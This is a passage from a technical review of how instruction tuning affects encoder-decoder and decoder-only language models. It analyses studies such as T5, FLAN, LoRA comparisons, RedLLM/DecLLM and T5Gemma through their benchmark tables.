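| T5 | encoder-decoder | 738 million | 52.9 | 56.8 | 3.9 |
| Flan-T5 | encoder-decoder | 783 million | 66.3 | 60.8 | −5.5 |
| Cerebras-GPT | decoder-only | 256 million | 45.9 | 48.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 | decoder-only | 774 million | 51.4 | 60.8 | 9.4 |
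| GPT-2 | decoder-only | 1.5 billion | 53.0 | 63.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-J | decoder-only | 6 billion | 58.3 | 64.7 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA | decoder-only | 7 billion | 58.3 | 65.7 | 7.4 |

Wu, Waheed and colleagues conclude that the encoder-decoders did better, particularly below 500 million parameters. The benchmark scores support this at around 250 million parameters but not at around 750 million, where the tuned GPT-2 scored four points higher than the tuned T5. This is partly because T5's entailment score dropped after tuning. The 738-million-parameter T5 scored 79.8 on RTE before tuning and 57.0 afterward, probably because Google had included labelled entailment data in its original training.

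The study can't show which architecture would do better at 7 billion parameters, since its largest encoder-decoder has 783 million. The team also trained the encoder-decoders at a learning rate 25 times that of the decoders, following the usual practice for each.

A smaller experiment in the same study is more useful for comparing datasets. Wu, Waheed and colleagues tuned T5 and GPT-2 on samples of 52,000 examples, each drawn from a single source. One source was Alpaca, an early machine-written dataset of open-ended requests.

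| Base model | Untuned | Alpaca | P3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 223 million | 48.9 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| T5, 738 million | 52.9 | 50.8 | 57.3 | 58.1 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 51.4 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 53.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

FLAN ranked first, P3 second and Alpaca third in all four models, although P3 and FLAN scored nearly the same in the largest. The ranking of these datasets therefore carried over from an encoder-decoder to a decoder, though only among models much smaller than LLaMA. The ranking is weak evidence of generalisation to new tasks, because at least four of the 15 benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and PIQA) are also in FLAN.

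On open-ended requests the order was different. When eight people rated the models' answers to 114 everyday requests, data in Alpaca's style helped more than P3 or FLAN. Flan-T5 did well on benchmarks but struggled with these requests until the team tuned it further on their own data, which lowered its benchmark average. The older collections therefore had the same weakness in an encoder-decoder as in LLaMA, which suggests that the data, not the move to decoders, was the main reason for it.

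### Step-by-step instructions

Methods are harder to trace from T5 to LLaMA than datasets are, because teams often test a new method on only one family of models. *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds a general procedure to each task in Super-NaturalInstructions. For example, one entailment task requires the letter E, C or N as an answer, but its definition explains the letters only loosely. The added steps are to compare the two sentences and choose E if they agree, C if they disagree and N if neither is clear.

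ChatGPT wrote the steps from the task's definition and then revised them using two solved examples. Human annotators judged about 88% of the procedures both correct and complete. The team put the steps before the definition and trained Tk-Instruct for two more passes through the data. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the 119 held-out tasks.

| Tk-Instruct model | Without steps | With steps | Difference |
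|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.6 | 43.6 | 1.0 |
| Large | 48.0 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 billion | 54.4 | 56.3 | 1.9 |
| 11 billion | 60.0 | 60.9 | 0.9 |

The content of the steps, and not just the extra training, seems to have raised the scores. When the team put the steps in random order, the 3-billion-parameter model got the same extra training but its score stayed at 54.4. However, the jumbled steps may have done enough harm to cancel a benefit from longer training. Adding steps at test time without further training raised the score by 0.6 points.

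These improvements are small. The team's run of the 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 60.0, while Wang, Mishra and colleagues had reported 62.0 for the same model. That difference is twice the gain from the steps. In a blind comparison of 357 answers from the 3-billion-parameter models, annotators preferred the new model in 17.6% of cases, preferred the old one in 12.6%, and had no preference in the rest.

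Wu, Zhao and colleagues expected the method to work on other language models, but they tested it only on T5 and write that they lacked the hardware to train larger ones. A stronger decoder might benefit less, because it may work out the steps from a short definition. The nearest test in *How Far Can Camels Go?* put worked reasoning in the target answers instead of the instructions. Training on these answers raised the GSM score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 14.5 to 40.0, but its BBH score only from 39.3 to 41.9. This method differs because the model learns to write its own reasoning for each question instead of receiving a procedure for the whole task.

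### Training on the instruction as well as the answer

Decoder-only models make another method possible. Developers normally discard the loss on the instruction's tokens, but they could keep it or give it a weight of its own:

L = −a Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − b Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first sum covers the instruction's tokens and the second covers the answer's. Conventional tuning sets a to 0 and b to 1. A standard encoder-decoder has no equivalent of the first sum, because its encoder generates no text.

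Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, set both weights to 1. This more than doubled the model's AlpacaEval score in the most favourable case. They found it most useful when the data has long instructions and short answers, or when there are few training examples. They attribute the benefit to less overfitting. A model that trains only on a few short answers can memorise them quickly, and training on the instructions too gives it much more text to learn from. They offer this as guidance for such cases, not as a replacement for conventional tuning.

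The T5-period collections fit the first situation closely. In the Flan sample used for *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the instruction and its input make up about 92% of the average example's length, compared with about 17% of the average turn in ShareGPT. *How Far Can Camels Go?* trained all its LLaMA models with the conventional loss. Some of the older data's weakness on AlpacaEval might therefore be due to the loss, although learning to predict instructions wouldn't obviously teach a model to write longer answers.

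Equal weights also have a drawback, because with Flan's proportions about 92% of the terms in the loss would be for text that the model never has to produce in use. Giving the instruction a smaller weight is a possible compromise. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the two weights separately and found that the conventional setting was often not the best one.

### The claim that tuning mostly teaches format

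In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that later tuning mainly shapes the format of its answers. They tuned LLaMA on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples. About three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the thousands of tasks in the older collections are mostly unnecessary for a well-pretrained decoder.

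In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues examined which tokens tuning changes. They had a tuned model write an answer, then gave the base model the same text up to each position and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. They did this for full finetuning, which adjusts all the weights, and for LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. With LoRA, an original weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices.

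After LoRA, the tuned model mostly chose the tokens that the base model would have chosen. Most of the differences were in the first 5% of each sentence, in words such as "However". Larger models changed less under both methods. These results fit the format claim well, since a model that learned new facts should differ from its base throughout a sentence.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that using up to 326 times as much data made no significant difference to LoRA models, although the models' scores rose modestly. As the data grew from 1,000 to 326,000 examples, GPT-4's ratings of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 3.72 to 4.10 for helpfulness and from 3.76 to 4.05 for factual accuracy.

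The training responses also affect benchmark scores when the instructions stay the same. Wu, Waheed and colleagues replaced Alpaca's answers with ones from gpt-3.5-turbo, which they told to be concise. The average benchmark score rose from 50.8 to 56.2 for the 738-million-parameter T5 and from 53.3 to 57.6 for the largest GPT-2. Shorter answers may have suited the benchmarks better, which would fit the format claim, but the new answers may also have been more accurate.

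The clearest evidence against a strong version of the claim comes from maths. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the GSM prompts contained eight worked solutions, so the untuned LLaMA already had examples of the right format. Tuning on worked reasoning still added 25.5 points at 13 billion parameters. The reasoning data probably includes GSM training questions, so the gain may not be a general skill, but it is hard to explain as a change of format. Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose data and note that data for a specific skill, such as step-by-step maths, may behave differently.

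### Full finetuning and lost knowledge

Ghosh and colleagues found that full finetuning changed tokens throughout each sentence and produced less accurate answers than LoRA. The table gives GPT-4's ratings of factual accuracy.

| LLaMA-2 model | Tuning examples | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 1,000 | 3.76 | 2.57 |
| 13 billion | 326,000 | 4.05 | 3.33 |
| 70 billion | 1,000 | 4.25 | 3.12 |
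| 70 billion | 326,000 | 4.43 | 3.75 |

Human experts linked 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully finetuned models to particular training examples, but only 13.9% of 500 such phrases from LoRA models. For example, a fully finetuned model's answer to a question about the longest and shortest English words included material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

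The comparison may be flawed, however, because the team used one learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods, and full finetuning usually needs a lower one. Another base model, Mistral 7B, scored 1.20 for accuracy and 1.77 for clarity after full finetuning on 52,000 Alpaca examples, compared with 4.29 and 4.88 after LoRA. A model that had only lost some facts should still write clearly, so Mistral's scores suggest that the training damaged the model as a whole. A milder form of the same problem could have affected LLaMA-2.

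*How Far Can Camels Go?* also counts against a general loss of knowledge. It fully finetuned LLaMA at every size, and the Tülu mixture raised MMLU scores each time, though only barely at 65 billion parameters. But MMLU is multiple choice, while Ghosh and colleagues tested free-form answers, where a model that has learned a fact can still add false details to make its answer longer. The safer conclusion is that full finetuning can make open-ended answers less accurate, and that how much depends heavily on the training settings.

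### More than 1,000 models under one protocol

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, chose their training settings more carefully. They first tried 96 combinations on Llama 3 8B and settled on a learning rate for full finetuning one fifth of Ghosh and colleagues'. They then trained 1,059 models from 12 decoder-only bases with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They used ten datasets, usually with 1,000 examples from each, and report results mainly for ten of the bases on 12 benchmarks.

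With these settings, the two tuning methods differed much less. Full finetuning did better on difficult maths, while LoRA did slightly better on average on open-ended questions. This makes it more likely that the large gap in the earlier study came partly from its learning rate.

Harada and colleagues found that a small dataset was often enough, as LIMA argued, but that it did not have to be hand-picked. In a test on three of the base models, using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 brought no consistent benefit. LIMA's carefully selected examples brought no substantial gain over 1,000 examples from Alpaca or UltraChat, two machine-written datasets.

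Tuning on FLAN data lowered scores on most benchmarks. The main exception was Natural Questions, a test of factual questions whose training set was part of the FLAN data. *How Far Can Camels Go?* reported a better result, with the Flan Collection raising the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's MMLU score by 8.3 points. The results may differ because Harada and colleagues didn't use the whole collection. They divided ten of FLAN's datasets into three groups and tuned each model on 1,000 examples from one group. The T5-period results had depended on variety across hundreds of tasks, and a model tuned on two to five datasets gets almost none of that variety. The base models were also newer and had less room to improve. The study is good evidence against tuning a modern decoder on a narrow set of short-answer tasks, but it provides little evidence about the full collection.

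Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the base model predicts a text, was a better guide to a dataset's benefit than its topic. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to bring larger gains. Similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark correlated only weakly with the gain (0.11), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Matching the subject did help in some cases, with maths data raising maths scores and coding data raising coding scores.

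Perplexity depends on the base model, so the best dataset for one model may not be the best for another. The overall pattern of gains was similar across the ten base models, and five underlying factors accounted for over 90% of the variation. But two datasets that had similar effects on one model could have unrelated or opposite effects on another. Rankings of tuning data can therefore change even between decoders of about the same size, so a change in ranking between T5 and LLaMA is not by itself evidence that architecture caused it.

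## Both architectures trained alike, from 150 million to 9 billion parameters

The 2022 BigScience experiment trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models the same way, but at only one size and with little pretraining by today's standards. In 2025, Google researchers compared the two architectures again over a wide range of sizes. In one comparison they trained both from scratch, and in two others they converted trained decoder-only models into encoder-decoders.

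### Five pairs trained from scratch

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues pretrained five encoder-decoders, called RedLLM, and five decoder-only models, called DecLLM. The models range from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, and each RedLLM is paired with a DecLLM of roughly the same size. Both kinds use current components, such as rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its vectors during attention. The encoder-decoders were less stable in training, so the team added a normalisation step to their attention layers.

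All ten models processed about 1.6 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's pretraining text. The decoder-only models learned to predict every next token in sequences of 2,048. In the encoder-decoder models, the encoder read the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence and the decoder learned to predict the rest.

The team then tuned every model on the Flan Collection for up to 190,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, or about 195 million examples. *The Flan Collection* reports that the dataset has roughly 15 million examples, so the models probably trained on many of them more than once.

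The scores below are averages over 13 test tasks. The few-shot prompts contained between three and eight solved examples, usually five.

| Parameters | Architecture | Zero-shot | Gain | Few-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | decoder-only | 21.1 → 30.0 | 8.8 | 26.2 → 30.1 | 3.9 |
| 150 million | encoder-decoder | 18.1 → 31.2 | 13.1 | 26.5 → 31.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | decoder-only | 24.4 → 43.7 | 19.3 | 32.8 → 41.6 | 8.8 |
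| 1 billion | encoder-decoder | 18.8 → 48.6 | 29.7 | 27.8 → 47.3 | 19.5 |
| 2 billion | decoder-only | 26.3 → 53.8 | 27.6 | 35.3 → 51.8 | 16.5 |
| 2 billion | encoder-decoder | 19.4 → 50.2 | 30.8 | 30.9 → 51.3 | 20.4 |
| 4 billion | decoder-only | 28.1 → 54.6 | 26.5 | 38.8 → 57.2 | 18.4 |
| 4 billion | encoder-decoder | 19.4 → 55.6 | 36.2 | 30.0 → 56.4 | 26.4 |
| 8 billion | decoder-only | 31.1 → 58.3 | 27.1 | 43.4 → 59.0 | 15.7 |
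| 8 billion | encoder-decoder | 20.0 → 59.7 | 39.7 | 35.1 → 61.3 | 26.2 |

Instruction tuning helped both architectures at every size and removed most of the difference between them. At 8 billion parameters, the decoder-only model led the encoder-decoder model by 11.1 points in zero-shot testing before tuning and trailed it by 1.4 points afterward.

After tuning, the encoder-decoder scored higher than the decoder-only model in zero-shot testing at every size except 2 billion parameters, where the decoder-only model led by 3.7 points. The encoder-decoder's lead did not change steadily with size. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report each model's best result during tuning and no repeated runs, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that either architecture is better.

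### The decoder's gain stopped growing at 2 billion parameters

The decoder's zero-shot gain grew quickly up to 2 billion parameters, then stayed between 26.5 and 27.6 points up to 8 billion. The gain was also nearly flat as a share of the distance to a perfect score, at 37% for 2 billion and 4 billion parameters and 39% for 8 billion.

DecLLM's gain stayed flat between 2 and 8 billion parameters, whereas the gain on MMLU in LLaMA and PaLM shrank sharply as the models got larger. These results are compatible because LLaMA and PaLM could already answer many MMLU questions before tuning, while the 8-billion-parameter DecLLM averaged only 31.1 on its tests. DecLLM's results don't show that the gain would stay flat in a much stronger decoder.

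The few-shot results hint that tuning adds less when the base model does better. Solved examples raised the untuned 8-billion-parameter decoder's score by 12.2 points but the tuned one's by only 0.8. As with OPT, the benefits of examples and tuning seem to overlap. The decoder's few-shot gain from tuning also fell from 18.4 points at 4 billion parameters to 15.7 at 8 billion, though a single drop is weak evidence of a trend.

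The encoder-decoder's zero-shot gain kept growing, from 30.8 points at 2 billion parameters to 39.7 at 8 billion. Nearly all of that growth came from a higher tuned score, since the untuned score hardly changed. Large encoder-decoders had lower scores than large decoders before tuning and about the same scores after it, so their larger gain doesn't show that they respond much better to instruction tuning.

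### Why the untuned encoder-decoder scored so low

The untuned encoder-decoders' zero-shot scores rose by only two points between 150 million and 8 billion parameters, even though the larger models were clearly better at predicting text. The 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder predicted text about as well as the 4-billion-parameter decoder, but scored 8.1 points lower in zero-shot testing and 3.7 lower with examples. After tuning, it scored 5.1 and 4.1 points higher.

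Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the decoder-only model leads early mostly because its pretraining is more like the tests, not because it is more capable. A typical test prompt stops where the answer should begin. The decoder-only model was trained to continue from every position in its pretraining text, including the ends of questions. The encoder-decoder was trained only to continue from the middle of a 2,048-token sequence, always for another 1,024 tokens, so a 50-token question with a one-word answer is very different from its training examples. The team also suspects that a different way of prompting would have shown more of what the encoder-decoders could do.

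The conjecture fits the reversal after tuning, but the tuning was long and covered many of the test tasks, so it could instead have taught the encoder-decoder these tasks almost from scratch. Solved examples, which show the expected format of an answer, narrowed the gap at 8 billion parameters only from 11.1 points to 8.2, less than one might expect if format were the whole problem. However, an encoder-decoder with this pretraining may also be poor at using examples. A short round of tuning on the answer format alone, without any of the test tasks, would better distinguish the two explanations.

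### Only two of the 13 test tasks were clearly held out

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call their tests downstream tasks and do not divide them into familiar and unfamiliar ones. *The Flan Collection* provides most of the information needed to make that division.

| Test tasks | Relation to the tuning data |
|---|---|
| BoolQ, RTE, ARC, ANLI | in the collection |
| HellaSwag | in the original FLAN data, which the collection absorbed |
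| UnifiedQA | a set of 46 question-answering tasks, all counted as part of the collection |
| GSM8K, StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA | a separate suite for step-by-step reasoning, not classed as held out |
| TriviaQA, WMT translation | not among the held-out tests |
| MMLU, BBH | held out |

*The Flan Collection* removed MMLU tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, one of its sources, to keep that exam unseen during tuning. For tasks that were included in tuning, it tested models on validation sets, which contain new questions from the same datasets.

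The averages therefore measure cross-task generalisation only to a small extent. Even if tuning had not improved the MMLU and BBH scores, the average could still have risen by 27 points. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues published single-task results only as charts. They point out that the encoder-decoders did much better on ANLI and the decoders on ARC, but the tuning data included both tasks.

The same problem affects the result for the smallest models. The 150-million-parameter decoder gained 8.8 points, whereas FLAN's small decoders got worse, but Wei and colleagues measured those losses on task clusters held out of training. The two results don't conflict, because a small model can improve at the tasks it trains on and still get worse at others.

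The experiment shows that the large Flan instruction dataset works about as well on a decoder as on an encoder-decoder of the same size, when tested mostly on the kinds of tasks the dataset contains. For developers, this means the data's usefulness on such tasks does not depend on T5's architecture. The experiment does not show whether the two architectures generalise equally well to unfamiliar tasks.

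### Equal parameters and equal computation favour different models

The pairs in the first table are matched by parameter count, so the decoder uses about twice the computation. The comparison below sets each encoder-decoder's tuned score against that of the decoder one size down, which uses a similar amount of computation.

| Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
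| 2 billion | 1 billion | 50.2 against 43.7 | 51.3 against 41.6 |
| 4 billion | 2 billion | 55.6 against 53.8 | 56.4 against 51.8 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 59.7 against 54.6 | 61.3 against 57.2 |

The encoder-decoder now scores higher in every comparison, by 1.8 to 9.7 points. The 2022 experiment also matched computation, and its encoder-decoder pretrained with span corruption did best after tuning. Much of the encoder-decoder's reputation for responding well to instruction tuning may therefore come from comparisons in which it has twice the parameters.

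Before instruction tuning, the decoder-only models predicted text better at every size than encoder-decoders with the same number of parameters. With the same amount of computation, the two architectures performed almost equally, although the decoder-only models used large amounts of training computation slightly more efficiently. Developers who judge a design by its pretraining loss would therefore have little reason to choose an encoder-decoder, even if it would work better for them after tuning.

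### Rebuilding Gemma 2 as an encoder-decoder

Pretraining a large encoder-decoder from scratch takes a lot of compute, and strong decoders already exist, so Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues initialized both the encoder and the decoder with Gemma 2's weights. Only the cross-attention was new. When the encoder and decoder were the same size, the team initialized cross-attention with the decoder's self-attention weights. In the 9B-2B model, where the sizes differ, the team initialized it randomly and trained it alone for 1,000 steps before training the whole model.

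The models then trained on up to 2 trillion further tokens. The main version of this training used prefix language modelling with distillation from a teacher model. The 2B-2B and 9B-9B models matched the original decoders after only tens of billions of tokens. The 9B-2B model took longer because its cross-attention had to be trained from scratch.

The team followed Gemma 2's recipe of supervised instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. They chose a new learning rate for the encoder-decoders. They also pretrained four smaller decoders and converted them to encoder-decoders, but gave the smaller models only supervised tuning. The table compares average scores after tuning. Parameter counts exclude embeddings.

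| Decoder-only parameters | Encoder-decoder parameters | Decoder-only score | Encoder-decoder score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 29 million | 6.2 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| 57 million | 113 million | 9.8 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| 205 million | 409 million | 12.9 | 17.5 | 4.6 |
| 780 million | 1.6 billion | 23.5 | 30.7 | 7.2 |
| 2.0 billion (Gemma 2 2B) | 4.0 billion | 39.0 | 46.1 | 7.1 |
| 8.3 billion (Gemma 2 9B) | 16.7 billion | 59.6 | 64.5 | 4.9 |

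The encoder-decoder led at every size, though not on every task. On WMT23, a translation test, the 2B-2B model trailed Gemma 2 2B by 5.3 points and the 9B-9B model trailed Gemma 2 9B by 0.9. Reinforcement learning can't account for much of the encoder-decoder's score, because it lowered the 2B-2B model's average by 0.3 points and raised the 9B-9B model's by 1.6.

Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues trained the models on Gemma 2's tuning data but don't report a separate score for held-out tests, meaning tests unlike that data. Google publicly released both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of *T5Gemma*, so other researchers can fill this gap and run other tests that the original comparison left out.

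### Much of the lead was there before tuning

Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues conclude that the encoder-decoder's advantage appears especially after instruction tuning. Its average lead grew from 1.8 to 7.1 points at 2B parameters and from 1.4 to 4.9 points at 9B. But they used different sets of tests before and after tuning, and warn that the two averages aren't directly comparable.

Six tests in their detailed results appear at both stages. The table gives the encoder-decoder's lead over its decoder-only counterpart on each test, with a minus sign where the decoder-only model was ahead.

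| Test | 2B pair, before | 2B pair, after | 9B pair, before | 9B pair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 18.0 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 7.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| MMLU (academic exam) | −5.1 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| BBH (difficult tasks) | 11.7 | 12.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.9 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Average | 7.8 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

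On the same six tests, the encoder-decoders' average lead hardly changed with tuning. At 2B, the lead shrank on four tests, and the average lead would have fallen without MMLU. Tuning raised the six-test average by 12.5 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.4 for its encoder-decoder, and by 11.9 and 12.2 for the 9B pair. These gains are approximate because the number of examples in the prompt changed between the two stages for both maths tests, but the change was the same for both architectures.

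The larger shift in the published averages is partly due to the removal of some tests. The suite used before tuning included TriviaQA, a factual recall test on which the 2B-2B model trailed Gemma 2 2B by 8.9 points. The suite for tuned models has no comparable test. An encoder-decoder that is better at reasoning but worse at factual recall would compare better with a decoder-only model on the second suite, even if tuning had the same effect on both architectures.

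MMLU at 2B is an exception. Tuning lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 51.9 to 49.8 and raised the encoder-decoder's from 46.8 to 61.5. Conversion may have disrupted the encoder-decoder's ability to answer in MMLU's format, and tuning may have restored it. That would explain its low starting score, but not why it scored 11.7 points higher than Gemma 2 2B after tuning.

### Twice the parameters and extra training

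If most of the lead existed before tuning, it must come from how the models were built. The encoder-decoders had the advantage of twice as many parameters, up to 2 trillion tokens of extra training, and bidirectional attention over the input.

Gemma 2 has no 4-billion-parameter decoder to compare with the 2B-2B model. Linear interpolation between the two tuned decoders, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives a decoder of that size about 49 points, compared with 46.1 for the encoder-decoder. The estimate is rough because it uses only two models, but it suggests that the encoder-decoder's lead could disappear at equal parameter counts. The gap is larger for the 9B-2B model, which has 10.4 billion parameters. It scored 50.6 after reinforcement learning, nine points below Gemma 2 9B, which has only 8.3 billion parameters.

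The encoder-decoders compare better for a user who cares more about speed. On GSM8K questions, the 2B-2B and 9B-9B models took about as long to answer as the decoders they came from. The 9B-2B model took about as long as Gemma 2 2B and scored 11.6 points higher. Among the models trained from scratch, the encoder-decoder's lead was also small or absent at equal parameters and clear at equal computation.

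To check whether extra training explained the improvement, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens. Its pretraining score rose from 47.9 to 48.6, while the converted model reached 49.7 with at most a third as many additional tokens. The extra training closed a little over a third of the 1.8-point gap between the original and converted models, so the team reasonably concludes that it can't explain the whole improvement.

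However, they report only the pretraining score for this control, and the claim that most needs checking is the 7.1-point lead after tuning. Pretraining scores don't reliably predict tuned scores. In the team's data, the rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.42 among models of the same size and was not statistically significant. The average score may also hide large gains on particular tests. Longer training helped the converted models most on tasks such as GSM8K and DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, and the same could be true of the decoder.

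The team also trained a 2B-2B encoder-decoder from scratch on 8 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning it scored 43.9, which is 4.9 points above Gemma 2 2B and 2.5 below the converted model, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on inheriting a finished decoder's weights. A version whose encoder used causal attention also beat Gemma 2 2B after tuning, by 2.7 points. However, both models had twice as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B.

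The team did not test how much of the tuned lead comes from extra training, though doing so would have taken fairly little compute. They could have applied the full tuning recipe to the decoder that had trained for longer, or to a converted model from the early point at which it had just caught up.

### T5Gemma 2 and a less equal comparison

In December 2025, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues repeated the conversion with Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. This time they used a mixture of gap-filling tasks for text and trained without a teacher model for about 2 trillion tokens. The encoder accepted images as well as text.

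The table averages scores on six text tests that the team ran before and after tuning: BBH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K, HumanEval, MBPP and Global MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam).

| Pair | Decoder-only before | Encoder-decoder before | Decoder-only after | Encoder-decoder after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.3 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 30.7 |
| 1B | 13.2 | 21.2 | 33.4 | 52.7 |
| 4B | 42.8 | 41.6 | 63.9 | 68.5 |

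Here the encoder-decoder gained on the decoder-only model during tuning. At 4B parameters, it went from 1.2 points behind to 4.6 points ahead. In the Gemma 2 models, by contrast, most of the encoder-decoder's lead existed before tuning.

The difference may come from the tuning, because this time the two architectures were tuned differently. Gemma 3's tuning used a stronger teacher model and reinforcement learning. T5Gemma 2 received a short round of learning from a teacher, with much less computation and no reinforcement learning. The team calls its results a lower bound, and more tuning might well have raised them. But a different recipe can also suit particular tests better, even if it uses less computation, so the comparison doesn't show that architecture caused the added lead.

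The smallest pair is especially hard to interpret. After tuning, Gemma 3 270M scored 1.9 on GSM8K, and its BBH score fell from 23.6 to 10.0. Such a large drop suggests that the model answered in an unexpected format or that the test settings suited it badly. A different prompt or more lenient answer extraction could remove some of the encoder-decoder's 21-point lead.

T5Gemma 2 did best on long inputs, where it averaged 62.5 at 4B after tuning, compared with Gemma 3's 50.1. But it trailed Gemma 3 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts (39.5 to 46.9), after leading before tuning (57.6 to 51.7). The short tuning may have weakened its ability to use very long texts, although the test settings may also have changed.

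As in the earlier conversion, the encoder-decoders scored lower on factual recall. Before tuning, the 1B-1B model was 10.8 points behind its decoder-only counterpart on TriviaQA, and the 4B-4B model was 12.6 points behind. The tests after tuning again included no comparable measure of recall, so it isn't known whether tuning narrowed the gap.

Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues released the pretrained models but not the tuned ones, which they had made only to illustrate what tuning could do. Other researchers can tune the pretrained models themselves but can't examine the tuned ones that produced the published scores. The parameter count again doubled, with 3.2 billion parameters in each stack of the 4B-4B model. Google DeepMind says this model has the same memory footprint as Gemma 3, which is hard to reconcile with a second stack of that size.

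### Encoder-decoders below 1 billion parameters

In *Return of the Encoder*, Elfeki, Liu and Voegele (2025) argue that passing everything through an encoder helps small models learn efficiently, though they accept that it may become a bottleneck in very large ones. They compared encoder-decoder and decoder-only models of equal size, at 330 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters.

The best 330-million-parameter encoder-decoder had 32 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, while the decoder-only model had 48 layers. After pretraining on 100 billion tokens, the two architectures scored nearly the same. This shows little, because every model scored about 25% or less on MMLU and ARC, no better than guessing on questions with four options.

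The team then fine-tuned each model on one task at a time: questions about a passage, essay writing, translation between programming languages, and summarisation. The encoder-decoder had an average ROUGE-L score of 54, and the decoder had 49. With a larger model as teacher, the scores were 55 and 51. In GPT-4's ratings, the encoder-decoder led by 2 points without the teacher and 6 with it, though the decoder did slightly better at essays without the teacher.

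Elfeki and colleagues tested each model on the task it was trained on, so their results can't show whether instruction tuning generalises. The decoder-only model may also have been at a disadvantage. The paper describes only span corruption for pretraining, and if both architectures used it, the decoder-only model lacked the training in next-token prediction that such models normally get.

The practical case for the encoder-decoder is stronger. On a GPU, a CPU and a mobile chip, it generated tokens about four to five times as fast as the decoder-only model and produced the first token 29% to 47% sooner. Someone who needs a small model for a single task could choose it for speed alone.

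The team found that the encoder-decoder still had an advantage at 1 billion parameters, and they asked others to find the size at which it ends. The models that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained from scratch show no clear turning point up to 8 billion parameters, but the encoder-decoders among them had no consistent advantage to lose at equal parameter counts.

### What came after in 2026

T5Gemma 2 was still in use as a modern encoder-decoder in October 2026, when *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with other models at turning structured facts into text. The largest T5Gemma 2 in the study has two 4-billion-parameter stacks, while the largest decoder-only model has 550 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. The comparison is useful for choosing a model for that task, but the models differ too much in size to show which architecture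 responds better to tuning.

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds, and most use a single decoder-style stack. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that giving them separate encoder and decoder stacks made better use of the same pretraining compute. With blocks of eight tokens, the change reduced their compute disadvantage against ordinary next-token models from 5.9 times to 4.6 times. Separate stacks evidently help models other than T5's successors, but this result is about pretraining and gives no reason to expect a larger gain from instruction tuning.

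*UltraBERT* (2026) suggests that encoder-decoders may benefit less than decoders from longer pretraining. It took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder, and tuned them on multiple-choice questions. With more pretraining, the tuned decoder kept improving while the tuned encoder levelled off. The same limit may not apply to RedLLM or T5Gemma, because the model that levelled off had no decoder and learned by restoring hidden words. But Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tuned their pairs only after the full 1.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, so their results can't show whether the encoder-decoder would improve as much as the decoder with much longer pretraining.

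## Whether reading the input in both directions explains the difference

Bidirectional attention over the input could explain why encoder-decoders sometimes score higher after instruction tuning. Researchers can test this with fairly little compute by removing the causal mask over the input in a decoder-only model.

Suppose a prompt contains a long passage about a shipwreck, followed by a question about the captain. In an encoder, the question can affect how the sentences about the captain are represented, starting in the first layer. In a causal decoder, the vector at position t is hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ), so the passage vectors are the same whatever the question is. They have to include any information a question might require, and attention from later tokens has to retrieve it.

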